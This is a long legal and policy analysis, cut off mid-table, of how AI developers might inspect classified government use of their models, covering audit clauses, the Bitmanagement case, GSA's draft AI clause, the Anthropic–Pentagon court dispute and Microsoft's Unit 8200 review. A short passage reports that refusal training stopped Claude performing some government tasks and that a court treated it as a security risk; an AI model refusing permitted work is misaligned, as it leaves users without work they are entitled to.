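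Neither charter makes the committee responsible for checking whether a customer has used a product as agreed. Lockheed and Cubic mainly have to manage their own performance, finances and security, and their charters reflect that. An AI developer would have to add suspected breaches to the committee's duties and have a contract that gave the directors a need-to-know. The committee might also have to meet more often than Lockheed's required minimum of twice a year, or months could pass before it considered a suspected breach.

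The committee would also struggle to explain its decisions to the other directors. Lockheed Martin requires its committee to report its actions to the full board, as far as their classification allows, and the board can generally revise those actions. If an AI developer copied these terms, its committee might recommend ending a profitable contract because of what the engineer saw, and directors without clearances could overrule the recommendation without hearing the reasons.

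## Contract clauses that let a developer inspect government use

An audit right would let a developer request records of its customer's conduct instead of waiting for an engineer to notice a problem. Federal contracts contain many audit rights, but they usually let the government inspect the company.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main set of federal purchasing rules, contains a typical audit clause, *52.215-2 Audit and Records-Negotiation* (2020). The clause applies to contracts whose price depends on the contractor's costs or hours, among others. The contractor must keep its records, including documents, accounting practices and data in any form, and let the contracting officer examine them. The regulation generally requires it to keep records available for three years after final payment, and to keep those relating to a dispute or lawsuit until it ends.

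The government needs the right to audit contractors because only their books can confirm the costs it is paying for. A developer that sets usage limits has a similar problem, since only the agency's records can confirm how the agency used the model. But those records would show what officials did, which is much more sensitive than what a contractor spent.

### Software audits and the federal terms that narrow them

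Commercial software companies inspect how customers use their software. Suppose a manufacturer buys 500 licenses for a design program. The contract might let the seller, or an accounting firm it hires, count the computers that have the program. If the count is 650, the manufacturer pays for another 150 licenses.

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts through which agencies across the government buy commercial products. Under GSA's *552.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions* (2023), a seller may keep a clause that lets it audit a government customer, but the seller must pay for any audit it requests. If the seller finds a discrepancy, it may bill the agency, but an agency that disputes the bill owes nothing until the dispute process ends.

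These terms work for missing licenses, which have a price, but a developer that found 12 forbidden sessions would have no obvious amount to bill. It also could not cut off the agency's access, because a seller that suspects a breach must generally keep performing the contract while it pursues its claim. It could get a court order against the government only if a statute explicitly provided for one.

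A developer that did not negotiate an audit right could not add one later by updating its online terms, because the government must agree to any change in its rights or obligations. The General Services Administration (GSA) clarified in a final rule in the Federal Register (2018) that its terms prevail where they conflict with a seller's. A parallel clause, GSA's *552.232-78 Commercial Supplier Agreements* (2018), was still in the agency's purchasing manual in June 2026.

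GSA's terms are not automatically part of an agreement that the Pentagon signs directly with a developer. But they show that federal buyers can accept inspection by a seller, at least when the worst that can happen is that the government owes money.

### How the Navy lost track of Bitmanagement's software

A long lawsuit over graphics software shows what can happen when a government customer keeps the records of its own use. Bitmanagement, a small German company, made a program that the US Navy used to view its bases in 3D. Users normally had to contact the company for a key that unlocked the program on a particular computer. In 2006 the Navy explained, through a reseller, that it could not approve this arrangement on its secure intranet. Bitmanagement supplied keys that worked on any computer, and so lost a simple way to count the computers running its program.

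The Navy later asked for a floating license, which lets a customer install a program widely but limits how many people can use it at once. Bitmanagement offered three ways of tracking use, the simplest being a list of users in a Word document. The Navy preferred Flexera, a tracking program it already ran on its own servers. By 2012 it had bought 38 licenses to use this way.

In July 2013 the Navy began installing the program across its network, eventually making 429,567 copies. Each copy included a desktop program and a browser plug-in. Because Flexera never monitored the plug-in, it did not limit the number of users to the number of licenses.

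The Navy was open with Bitmanagement about the installations. A Navy manager told the company by email that the Navy would install the program on more than 350,000 computers and monitor use through Flexera, and the company's replies to such updates were generally warm. TorrentFreak's *U.S. Navy Under Fire in Mass Software Piracy Lawsuit* (2018) reported that Bitmanagement discovered the program on 100,000 computers, but not how. It is also unclear how the company learned that the Flexera tracking had failed. Bitmanagement sued in July 2016, three years after the installations began.

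The trial court found that the company's emails and conduct had given the Navy an implied license to make the copies, so the government owed nothing. The appeals court reversed that result in *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (O'Malley and Newman, 2021). Judge O'Malley, writing for the court, agreed that there was an implied license but held that it required tracking. Without working tracking, the license did not cover the copies, so making them infringed the company's copyright. Judge Newman would have found no license.

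The government argued that tracking was only a promise, so Bitmanagement should have sued for breach of contract. Courts usually treat a contract term as a promise unless the parties plainly meant it as a condition. O'Malley thought this was a rare exception, because Bitmanagement had no sensible reason to allow unlimited free copies without tracking. She also rejected the government's excuse that the company had supplied software Flexera couldn't track, since only the Navy could have checked.

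Bitmanagement asked for $200 a copy, or $85,913,400, and got $154,400, less than 0.2% of that. The trial court based the award on the license it found the two sides would have agreed on in 2013, which covered 597 individual licenses at $200 each and 100 floating licenses at $350 each. The appeals court upheld the award in January 2025 (Stark, 2025, *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States*).

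The Navy produced usage logs for only two of the three years, and only for use with one Navy platform. For the missing year, the court used the higher of the two known figures, 224 users. *4 Lessons for Contractors From the Bitmanagement Saga*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that the failure to track use both let the lawsuit go forward and helped keep the award small.

An AI developer could therefore make logging and inspection an explicit condition of its license, so that using the model without them would infringe its copyright. If the government did so anyway, the developer could still recover only money, because the statute under which Bitmanagement sued allows no other remedy. The court's method of estimating what the Navy would have paid for 597 more users also fits forbidden uses badly, because a developer that refused to license its model for mass surveillance at any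 price would have no price to estimate.

### What classification changes in an audit clause

The Navy dispute was about how many people had used a program on a restricted intranet. A developer checking whether users followed its usage limits on a classified network needs to know what they did with the model, and secrecy affects every part of the audit clause.

| Part of the clause | Ordinary software audit | On a classified network |
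|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A yearly date, or a suspicion of overuse | The developer rarely sees enough to suspect anything, so it needs fixed dates |
| Scope | Every computer with the program | The contract cannot list programs whose existence is secret |
| Records kept | Counts of installations and users | Prompts, answers and the purpose of the work, all probably classified |
| Inspector | The seller's staff or an accounting firm | Someone with a clearance, a need-to-know and access to each compartment |
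| Place | Often remote | A secure government room, where the notes must usually stay |
| Report | Full results to the seller | A sanitized report that an official has approved |
| Disagreements | Negotiation, arbitration or a court | The government may withhold the evidence from a court |
| Remedy | Payment for the missing licenses | No obvious price, and cutting off the model could disrupt a mission |

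A developer that copied its commercial audit clause into a classified contract might never be able to use it. A clause allowing inspection "on reasonable suspicion" would be nearly useless, because the developer would already need some evidence before it could ask for more.

### A workable draft

A better clause would use an independent inspector. The FBI objected in the Twitter case that private lawyers owe duties to their clients, and an inspector who works for neither side would partly answer that. The inspector would also have no product to sell to the agency. In plain words, and with invented numbers, the clause might read:

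1. The agency is buying a review of whether its use of the model stays within the listed limits. The inspector assists the agency's own oversight.
2. The system stores every prompt, answer and risk score for 18 months, with the office and task they belong to. The agency may use the model only while this logging works.
3. Each quarter, a program picks 300 sessions at random from all offices and compartments that use the model, and adds the 100 with the highest risk scores. The agency may withhold a session but must count it.
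4. The agency and the developer jointly choose the inspector. The agency sponsors the necessary clearances, and the developer pays for the work.
5. The inspector reads the sessions on government premises and leaves all notes there.
6. The inspector may ask an office why it ran a sampled session. The office has 15 working days to answer.
7. Within 30 days of each review, the agency gives the developer an unclassified form. It states how many sessions the inspector read, how many the agency withheld, how many seemed to breach a limit, and which limit.
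8. The agency's general counsel and the developer try to settle any disagreement about a finding. If they fail, either may use the contract's formal disputes process.
9. The agency must stop any use that it or the disputes process finds to be a breach. If it does not, or if two forms in a row fail to arrive, the developer may end the contract with 180 days' notice.

The opening term is meant to support a need-to-know. The notice period is set at 180 days to respect the White House's rule against companies blocking AI that missions depend on, though an agency might still consider that too short.

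### How the government could empty it

The inspector might never get access, because the clearance is slow or the compartment is closed. The developer could ask for a clause that ends the license if no inspector has started work by a set date, but few agencies would risk losing a model they rely on because of a vetting delay.

Withheld sessions are a less obvious problem. If 1% of all sessions were forbidden, a random sample of 300 would miss all of them only about 5% of the time, so a clean result on all 300 would be fairly good evidence that the true rate was below 1%. But if the agency withheld 30 of the 300, all 30 might be forbidden, and the true rate could be around 10%. A developer should negotiate hard over how many sessions the agency can withhold, because a few refusals can remove most of the sample's value as evidence, even if the agency has honest reasons for each one.

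An office could answer every question about purpose with "foreign intelligence," which would meet the 15-day deadline but tell the inspector almost nothing. To learn more, the inspector would need the tasking documents, which the agency may guard more closely than the prompts.

An official could also decide that the quarterly numbers are classified, even if the two sides had agreed in advance that they were not. The developer would at least know that a form was missing, so the draft attaches a consequence to a missing form.

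Analysts could avoid the inspection by taking sensitive work to another company's model. This would often be easy because the Pentagon now buys from several developers, and analysts might do it without bad intent, since people tend to choose the tool with less paperwork. The developer's own model would at least not be doing the forbidden work, but if the developer wanted to prevent mass surveillance rather than just avoid taking part in it, the clause would have failed.

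The simplest way to make an inspection clause ineffective is to omit the usage limits it would enforce. A contract that permits "any lawful use" would set no limits beyond the law itself, and the agency's own lawyers would probably expect to decide what the law allows.

### What is public about the AI contracts

No contract text made public so far clearly gives an AI developer a right to inspect classified use, though the full contracts are unpublished and could include one. GSA's terms for commercial purchases bar sellers from treating their agreements as confidential, but the public has seen the Pentagon's AI agreements mainly through leaks, company statements and a lawsuit.

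The papers from The Intercept's lawsuit describe prototypes meant to "improve military advantage" in areas from logistics to intelligence. They provide for the exchange of briefings and test data, but not for a developer's right to inspect records of actual use. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told The Intercept that the papers show engineers "working in lockstep" with the department. A company can evidently work that closely with a customer without any published right to check how the customer uses its product.

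If an unpublished contract with one of Anthropic's partners contained an audit right, that right apparently did not let Anthropic see how the Pentagon used Claude. OpenAI has not published a clause that entitles it to the records it would need to verify that the government observes its red lines, though the redacted section on system oversight in its contract could contain one.

Google's classified terms seem to give it less to enforce. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* summarizes a report by The Information, which cited a person familiar with the matter. The 2026 contract reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose" and states that the system "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google also agreed to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

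Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, thinks the words about intention have no legal force. In his view, they signal that such uses would be unwelcome, but the Pentagon would not breach the contract by going ahead. If he is right, an inspector could find a mass surveillance program running on Google's model and still have no breach to report. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, says "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require human involvement between the choice of a target and the order to fire.

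Google's contract also reportedly denies the company "any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Read literally, this does not forbid inspection, because a company can review past use without controlling or vetoing decisions. But a government lawyer could argue that regular inspection would put pressure on operational decisions, and no reported term gives Google an express inspection right to cite in response.

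On May 1 the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements on AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). With that many suppliers, the Pentagon can more easily replace a developer that insists on inspection.

### GSA's draft AI clause

GSA's first draft of *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the most detailed public proposal for government AI contracts, would have made it harder for developers to inspect government use. It would have let agencies use a model for "any lawful Government purpose", barred the model from refusing requests because of the developer's own policies, and overridden any conflicting vendor terms. GSA released the draft soon after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases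 Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*.

The draft also called for "eyes off" handling of government data, including prompts, answers, metadata and logs. Company staff could look at the data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to incidents, and the agency could see a record of each time they did. Developers could still freely use purely technical figures such as token counts (a measure of how much text a model handles) and processing times, which show how heavily an agency uses a model but not what it uses it for.

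Another term barred companies from using government data to inform their "strategy, operations or other business decisions". If an engineer came across a session of forbidden use while fixing a fault, the company might have broken the contract by considering that session when deciding whether to renew.

Meanwhile, the government gave itself the right to run its own tests on the live system at any time, without revealing them to the developer, and to ask for documents to verify the developer's compliance.

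The draft left some room for developer inspection. A contracting officer could authorize other uses of the data in writing, and the parties to an order could agree to change the data terms. Developers also had to supply tools that let the government keep detailed records of all processing. An inspector would want those records, so an agency that agreed to a review would already have most of what it needed.

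GSA published a revised version in June. It dropped the broad license for "any lawful Government purpose" and added protections for contractors, including for trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The definition of government data still covers everything an agency puts into a model and everything the model produces, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The clause is meant for GSA's government-wide contracts, so it would not directly set the terms of the Pentagon's classified agreements. But officials often borrow standard language, and this draft contains a lot of language an agency could use to refuse an inspection.

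PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, had commented on the first draft in March and welcomed several of the changes. In August it asked for more, including narrower government claims to data and intellectual property, a phased start, and a fix for duties that developers of open-weight models could not meet. (Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer may not know who its customers are.)

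### The case for refusing and the case for asking

The government's public arguments have mostly been about usage limits, but they also apply to inspection. The main one is about who controls the military. Voters choose the president, the president and Congress direct the armed forces, and commanders answer to them. An official can reasonably object to a private AI company, which nobody elected, going through the records of military decisions and judging them.

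A developer can argue that inspection gives it less power than control would. Reading records of three-month-old sessions would not give it a say in a current operation, unlike the real-time calls for permission that the Pentagon said Anthropic expected. This argument is good only if the developer can do little with what it learns. If a finding lets a company withdraw a model during a war, officers may start to choose tasks based on how the inspector might react. The government's main concern is then what the developer can do about a finding, so a developer that wants access may have to accept a mild remedy.

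The secrecy objection is harder to answer, because random sampling would expose the inspector to many unrelated programs. After a year or two, the inspector might know more about an agency's secret work than almost anyone employed there, and would be an obvious target for foreign spies. Using a separate inspector for each compartment would reduce the damage from any one leak, but it would cost more, and nobody would see the whole pattern of use.

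The government can also argue that it already has lawyers and inspectors general (officials who investigate their own agencies) for this. They have the clearances and often know the law better than a developer's engineers. But they mostly look for violations of law and policy, and may take little interest in a contract limit that goes beyond the law. Their findings may also stay inside the government, so the developer would still not know whether the agency had followed the contract.

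Developers want inspection rights mainly because they make promises about classified use that they cannot otherwise check. The more than 600 Google employees who protested the company's Pentagon contract argued that its representatives could not know how the military used the technology. They concluded that Google could be sure of avoiding harm only by refusing all classified work. An audit right would give developers an option between refusing the work and simply trusting the customer. Audits could also show developers which safeguards fail in practice, which the agency should want to know too.

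A developer may still decide not to ask for inspection rights. It would probably have to pay for the inspection, and it could lose the contract to a competitor that asks for nothing. If the inspector found a breach, the developer could no longer say it hadn't known. If every developer requested the same clause, none would be at a competitive disadvantage for asking. Comments on GSA's draft were one opportunity to propose such a clause, but the requests PSC listed in August were about costs, ownership and timing.

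## What developers have learned without a right to inspect

A developer without an audit right can still question its business partners, read the news, study its own accounts and, if a dispute reaches court, read the government's filings. Anthropic asked a partner about a military operation, and the Pentagon later used the question as evidence against the company. Microsoft was able to learn more about an Israeli intelligence unit because the unit kept its data on Microsoft's commercial cloud.

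### What Anthropic knew about Claude's use

Anthropic could describe the government's use of Claude in general terms. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that national security agencies used it extensively for work such as intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation. A company can learn that much from its contracts and sales meetings, but it would need to know far more to tell whether an analyst had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans.

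The fullest public account of what Anthropic could not see is the August 2026 summary judgment order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Rita Lin described three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens, and requires users to accept a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the only real-time safeguard was the monitor whose risk scores Anthropic cannot read, and the company had no technical means to enforce the usage policy, which was a contract term.

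Training was the only remaining layer that could affect a session. Anthropic can train a model to refuse requests that state a forbidden purpose, but an analyst might never state one.

Anthropic said that, outside the negotiations over usage limits, its government customers had only praised Claude's performance. Such praise shows a developer that its product works, but not how agencies use it, since an agency that used Claude to build files on peaceful protesters might have been just as pleased.

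The Pentagon, meanwhile, could inspect Anthropic's product closely. It tested each new model and, during the dispute, audited the Anthropic technology it already had for malicious or unintended intrusions. Lin noted that the government did not claim to have found any wrongdoing.

According to an internal memo published by The Information, Amodei told employees on February 27 that the "safety layer" OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on was "safety theater". His opinion deserves some skepticism because he was criticizing a rival that had just won the Pentagon's business. But his own company had a monitor on classified networks that it could not read, so he presumably knew how little use the monitor was to the company.

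### How reliable the court's facts are

A judge can grant summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, when the evidence leaves no genuine dispute about the facts that matter. When Lin called a fact undisputed, she meant that the other side had not contested it with evidence, and nobody had inspected the Pentagon's networks for the court.

Most of the technical facts, including Anthropic's inability to see prompts, read risk scores, or alter a deployed model, come from the sworn declaration of Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector. According to AIChief, Ramasamy joined Anthropic in 2025 after six years at Amazon Web Services, where he oversaw AI deployments for government clients, including on classified systems. He was well placed to know how such systems work, but he also had a reason to stress how little Anthropic could do, because the Pentagon had accused the company of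 being able to sabotage its own product.

The government had an even stronger reason to contradict Ramasamy, because its original case relied on Anthropic having a back door into deployed models. It could have asked the people who run its networks whether one existed, but it offered no evidence of one and abandoned the claim. It also used his description of the Pentagon's testing in its own argument. His account of what Anthropic could not reach is therefore hard to doubt.

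Lin wrote that Anthropic had no "direct visibility" into the Pentagon's use, but the company may have heard about a project informally from a partner. The undisputed facts include Anthropic's facility clearance but no mention of a cleared employee who could see a prompt or a risk score. Ramasamy's reported remark about cleared personnel concerned model development, so even if it is accurate, it would not show that any employee had such access.

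Anthropic received the internal papers behind its designation only after it sued, and it learned a good deal from them about why the Pentagon had turned against it. They included a four-page memo by Emil Michael that Lin said contained the government's entire rationale. The government filed its whole administrative record publicly. The documents that Lin describes are mostly emails, letters, news coverage and social media posts, and none is a log of prompts or a report on a task that Claude performed. The dispute was over whether the Pentagon could trust Anthropic, so the Pentagon did not have to reveal what it had done with the model.

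### The question about a military operation

An Anthropic executive commented to a Pentagon supplier of operational support software about Claude's role in a military operation. Lin did not name the executive, the supplier or the operation, but press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro by US forces in January 2026.

Lin also did not explain how the executive came to know or suspect that Claude was involved. But a developer that cannot see prompts has to ask someone closer to the work, and the software supplier is an obvious choice.

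The Pentagon took the comment very seriously. In his memo of March 2, Michael wrote that Anthropic's risk had risen in stages. He said the company had insisted on terms stricter than the law, claimed a role in approving operations, and aired the dispute in the press. Finally, he wrote, its leaders had questioned a use of Claude that their terms clearly permitted, during active military operations.

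Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback* quotes the appeals court in Washington as saying the episode caused "alarm" at the Pentagon and at the prime contractor that supplied Claude. Both feared that Anthropic might disable its software and endanger troops. The article presents these words as the court's own, but part of the passage closely matches a line that Lin quotes from Michael's memo, so the court was probably repeating the Pentagon's account.

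Anthropic said it had no objection to the operation. Amodei confirmed this to the Pentagon before the government took any action against the company, and the government does not dispute that he did. In his public statement of February 26, he also wrote that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations or tried to limit the use of its technology case by case.

Quite possibly, an executive questioned the use and the company then decided it was acceptable. The company may even have reached that decision by asking. Lin found the record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the task, worried that the use was illegal or immoral, or had some other concern. Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop the use.

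Lin refused to treat the episode as a sign of future sabotage. She wrote that a technology supplier does not become "a potential adversary of the United States" whenever it asks "probing questions". Anthropic had asked about one use and taken no further action, and she could not see how this led the government to fear that the company would poison its models.

The episode shows that informal questions work poorly as oversight. The supplier had its own relationship with the Pentagon to protect and no evident duty to help Anthropic with oversight. Because there was no agreed procedure, the Pentagon could read a request for information as a threat to withdraw support. The undisputed facts don't suggest that Anthropic received an answer it could verify.

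A contract could make the same question routine by naming an official to receive such inquiries, setting a deadline for replies, and stating that an inquiry does not affect the customer's access to the model. The Pentagon might still dislike being asked, but it would be harder for it to say the question was a surprise.

### The disputed call for permission

In his memo, Michael also accused Anthropic of claiming "an approval role in the operational decision chain", but he did not give a basis for the accusation. In a declaration of March 24, after Anthropic had sued, he said he meant the real-time calls for exceptions that, by his account, Anthropic's leaders had asked for in December. Lin described the same proposal as an offer to permit exceptions to the usage policy.

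Both descriptions could be fair. Under an absolute ban on lethal autonomous warfare, the Pentagon could never use Claude for it. If the Pentagon could ask for exceptions, it could sometimes use Claude this way, which is formally more freedom. But a commander with missiles on the way would have to wait while a company in San Francisco decided. An official could reasonably prefer a fixed rule, since the military can plan around it.

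The calls would also have been an unreliable way to detect breaches. Anthropic would have heard only about uses that the Pentagon recognized as forbidden and was willing to disclose. An office with a narrow definition of "mass surveillance" would have seen no need to call. A rule requiring notice within, say, 30 days of an exception would give the developer much of the same information without making a commander wait, but it would miss the same cases.

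### How two courts judged Anthropic's conduct

On February 27 Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the US military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute allowed an order that broad. The formal letter that followed was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) read it as covering only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their Pentagon contracts.

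The two courts that reviewed Anthropic's designations reached opposite results on the same dispute, partly because they applied different statutes.

| | California district court | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
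| Conduct covered | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Could Anthropic enforce its limits by technical means? | No | Yes, through training |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
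| Result | Designation struck down on August 27 | Designation upheld on September 25, by two votes to one |

The difference between "subvert" and "manipulate" mattered a great deal. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, held that a supplier can manipulate a product without any bad motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Training Claude not to perform certain tasks therefore counted as manipulation. The California court's statute required the government to show a risk from an adversary, and Lin read that law as aimed at covert acts, which would exclude openly negotiated contract terms.

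The two courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic could enforce its usage policy technologically. Lin found that it could not. Katsas wrote that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", and that the Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a critical defense system might "fail to engage". MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that he pointed to restrictions that had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users.

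Some of this disagreement may be about timing. Anthropic can train a model to refuse certain requests before delivering it, but cannot access the delivered copy to enforce anything afterward. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals the appeals court cited. If these were the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, they came from the commercial Claude and are weak evidence of how Claude Gov would behave in a weapons system.

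A developer that cannot see how a customer uses its model has more reason to train the model to refuse requests, but the court in Washington let the Pentagon treat such training as a security risk. A developer that received reliable reports of use might be comfortable delivering a model that refused less. That gives an agency a practical reason to accept some inspection, although the Pentagon would plainly prefer to have neither inspection nor refusals.

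The question about the operation also had some effect in Washington. According to MeriTalk, the majority cited a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation. The dispute had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as expected. It was one of several reasons, and Anthropic's refusal to accept "all lawful uses" probably mattered more. This does not show that one question will get a developer excluded, but a developer's lawyers may well advise employees to stop asking such questions.

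Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its product. She warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat. Michael welcomed the decision because, he wrote, no private company would now "insert their opinions in the chain of command".

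Both cases have involved further appeals. AP (2026) reported that the government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction in April, but the two sides agreed to pause the appeal until the court in Washington ruled. Lin has since issued a permanent injunction. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, published after the September ruling, reports no further action in the California case.

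In April, the appeals court in Washington had refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed what it called a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

Anthropic argued in its October 13 rehearing request that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

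### How Microsoft checked on Unit 8200

In 2025, Microsoft learned more about a military customer, Israel's Unit 8200, without reading any of the unit's data. Unit 8200 is a military intelligence unit that intercepts phone calls and other communications. In August, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that the unit had stored recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's commercial cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

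Microsoft had already investigated the Israeli military's use of its products that spring, interviewing dozens of employees and reviewing documents. In May 2025 it announced that it had found no evidence that the military had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to harm people or had broken the company's terms. It acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

After The Guardian's story, Microsoft opened a second review with help from outside lawyers. The reviewers examined the company's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents and employees' messages, and did not open the customer's files. On September 25 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, announced that they had found evidence supporting parts of the story, including the Israeli defense ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then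 disabled some of the ministry's storage and AI subscriptions.

Microsoft could see from its business records how much storage the ministry used and where, but not that the stored files were recordings of phone calls. That information came from the journalists and their sources. Microsoft needed both the records and the reporting to act with any confidence, because a large storage bill is normal for a defense ministry, and the ministry could more easily have denied a newspaper story without supporting records.

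The first review should worry a developer that plans to rely on its staff, because Microsoft did not learn from dozens of interviews what a team of reporters found within months. The employees it interviewed may not have known what the unit was storing, or may not have volunteered it, or the interviewers may have asked about other things.

### What would be missing on a classified network

Microsoft ran the servers, billed the customer for usage, and could switch the service off. A developer whose model runs on a classified network, such as Anthropic with Claude Gov, had none of these advantages.

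A developer might still have some business records. If the prime contractor paid by use, the developer would need at least a total for each invoice. But many contracts charge a flat fee, so their invoices wouldn't track use. The hosting company would have better figures, but the agency could treat them as classified if they revealed how busy a secret program was.

Even good figures would probably reveal less about a language model's use than they did about Azure's. Phone recordings take up a lot of space, so a large collection noticeably increases a storage bill. Prompts and answers are mostly short text, and a forbidden one uses no more computing power than a permitted one of the same length.

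Suppose 10,000 people at an agency each send a model 10 prompts a day. If twenty of them start a forbidden surveillance project and each send 100 prompts a day, the agency's total rises from 100,000 to 101,800, or 1.8%. A developer that saw only the total would almost certainly not notice, because holidays and news events would change it by more than that.

If the developer received separate figures for each office, and the 20 analysts made up one office, it would see that office's use rise from 200 prompts a day to 2,000. The agency might not want to disclose which offices it has, but it could give each one a permanent code number and report the figures by number. The developer would then know that something had changed at, say, Office 14, but not whether the analysts were tracking Americans or translating foreign newspapers.

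Microsoft learned from the press what the files contained. Journalists have also reported on classified uses of AI, including in the Maduro operation and the war in Iran. But their American sources risk prison and the loss of their careers, so a developer cannot expect a story about every breach. The developer's cleared staff also could not confirm such a story, whereas Microsoft's reviewers could check The Guardian's report against the company's own accounts and emails.

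A developer could still ask the agency what Office 14 was doing. Anthropic's experience suggests that the developer should agree in advance on who will receive that question, and should not ask a supplier that answers to the same customer.

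## What can follow a suspected breach

The engineer who saw an analyst match 40,000 Ohio addresses against airline bookings can lawfully report it to several officials, but none of them has to tell her company. Even if her company learns of a breach, it may have no right to stop work and no evidence that a court can hear.

### Officials the engineer can tell

If a cleared employee of the developer suspects that a military command has breached the usage limit, she would probably go first to the program's security officer, who can tell her where she may write down her account and who may read it. She could then go to the contracting officer, who manages the contract for the government. He can ask the command for an explanation and remind it of the limit, but he may not have access to the compartment, and his own office wants the program to keep running.

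An inspector general is more independent and can examine records that the command would not show a contractor. Congress can question the agency's leaders and controls its budget. For intelligence work, a 1998 law lets a contractor who wants to bring an "urgent concern" to Congress report it to an inspector general, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2019).

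A cleared developer employee who suspects a breach is still bound by her nondisclosure agreement, so she has to give the classified details through a classified channel to someone entitled to receive them. An inspector general might confirm the breach, have the analyst who committed it disciplined, and close the file without the developer hearing about it.

### Protection against reprisals

Her main protection on a Pentagon contract is section 4701 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. It bars a contractor or subcontractor from firing, demoting or otherwise punishing an employee for disclosing certain kinds of wrongdoing. These include a violation of law related to a Pentagon contract, an abuse of authority, gross mismanagement, and a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. She only has to reasonably believe that her information is evidence of one of these, so she can be wrong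 about the Ohio session and still be protected.

The cleared employee also has to tell the right person. That can be an inspector general, a member of Congress, law enforcement, or a Pentagon employee who oversees or manages contracts. The contracting officer clearly qualifies. The program's security officer might not, since his job is to protect secrets, so she should not report only to him.

The list also includes anyone at the engineer's own company who is responsible for investigating or addressing misconduct. A developer could give that responsibility to a cleared employee and write it into the classified contract. The engineer could then report to someone inside the company with legal protection, provided that employee had access to the same information.

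If the company punishes an employee for reporting a suspected breach, she has three years to complain to the Pentagon's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The Pentagon can then order the company to reinstate her with back pay. If the Pentagon refuses or has issued no order after 210 days, she can sue the company in federal court. Extending the investigation, which requires her consent, can lengthen that wait to 390 days. She cannot sign these rights away in an employment contract.

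A cleared employee's remedies are mostly against her employer, although the pressure to punish her may come from the customer. A company may not punish her merely because an official asks it to, but it may comply with an order that leaves it no discretion if the official has the authority to give that order. An agency could probably also end her access to the network permanently by canceling the repair task, though she would keep her job.

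Section 4701 does not cover work for intelligence agencies. Contractor employees there have to rely on section 3234 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code (*Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community*). It protects reports to the director of national intelligence, the appropriate inspector general, the congressional intelligence committees, and supervisors at the agency or the company. A report keeps its protection even if the employee made it orally or as part of her normal duties, which matters for staff whose job is to review sessions.

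Section 3234 protects an employee only if her disclosure is "lawful". The head of her company is on the section's list of recipients, but telling him classified details would still be unlawful if he had no clearance. The section also leaves enforcement to the president and, unlike section 4701, does not give her an express right to sue.

The two laws may leave a gap. Section 4701 excludes disclosures about the intelligence community, which includes the intelligence branches of the Army, Navy and other services. Section 3234 covers only six named agencies, including the CIA and the NSA, and any others whose principal function the president has determined to be foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. An engineer repairing a tool for an Army intelligence unit might therefore have neither protection.

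Both laws protect employees but not their companies, so neither would help the developer if the agency responded to the engineer's report by giving the next contract to a competitor.

### When a use breaks only the company's limit

Protection is much less certain if the use was legal but broke the usage limit. Neither law mentions a government customer's breach of contract. The table applies section 4701 to four invented cases in which the use breaks a developer's ban on mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

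| What the engineer sees | Does it break the law? | Would section 4701 protect her report? |
|---|---|---|
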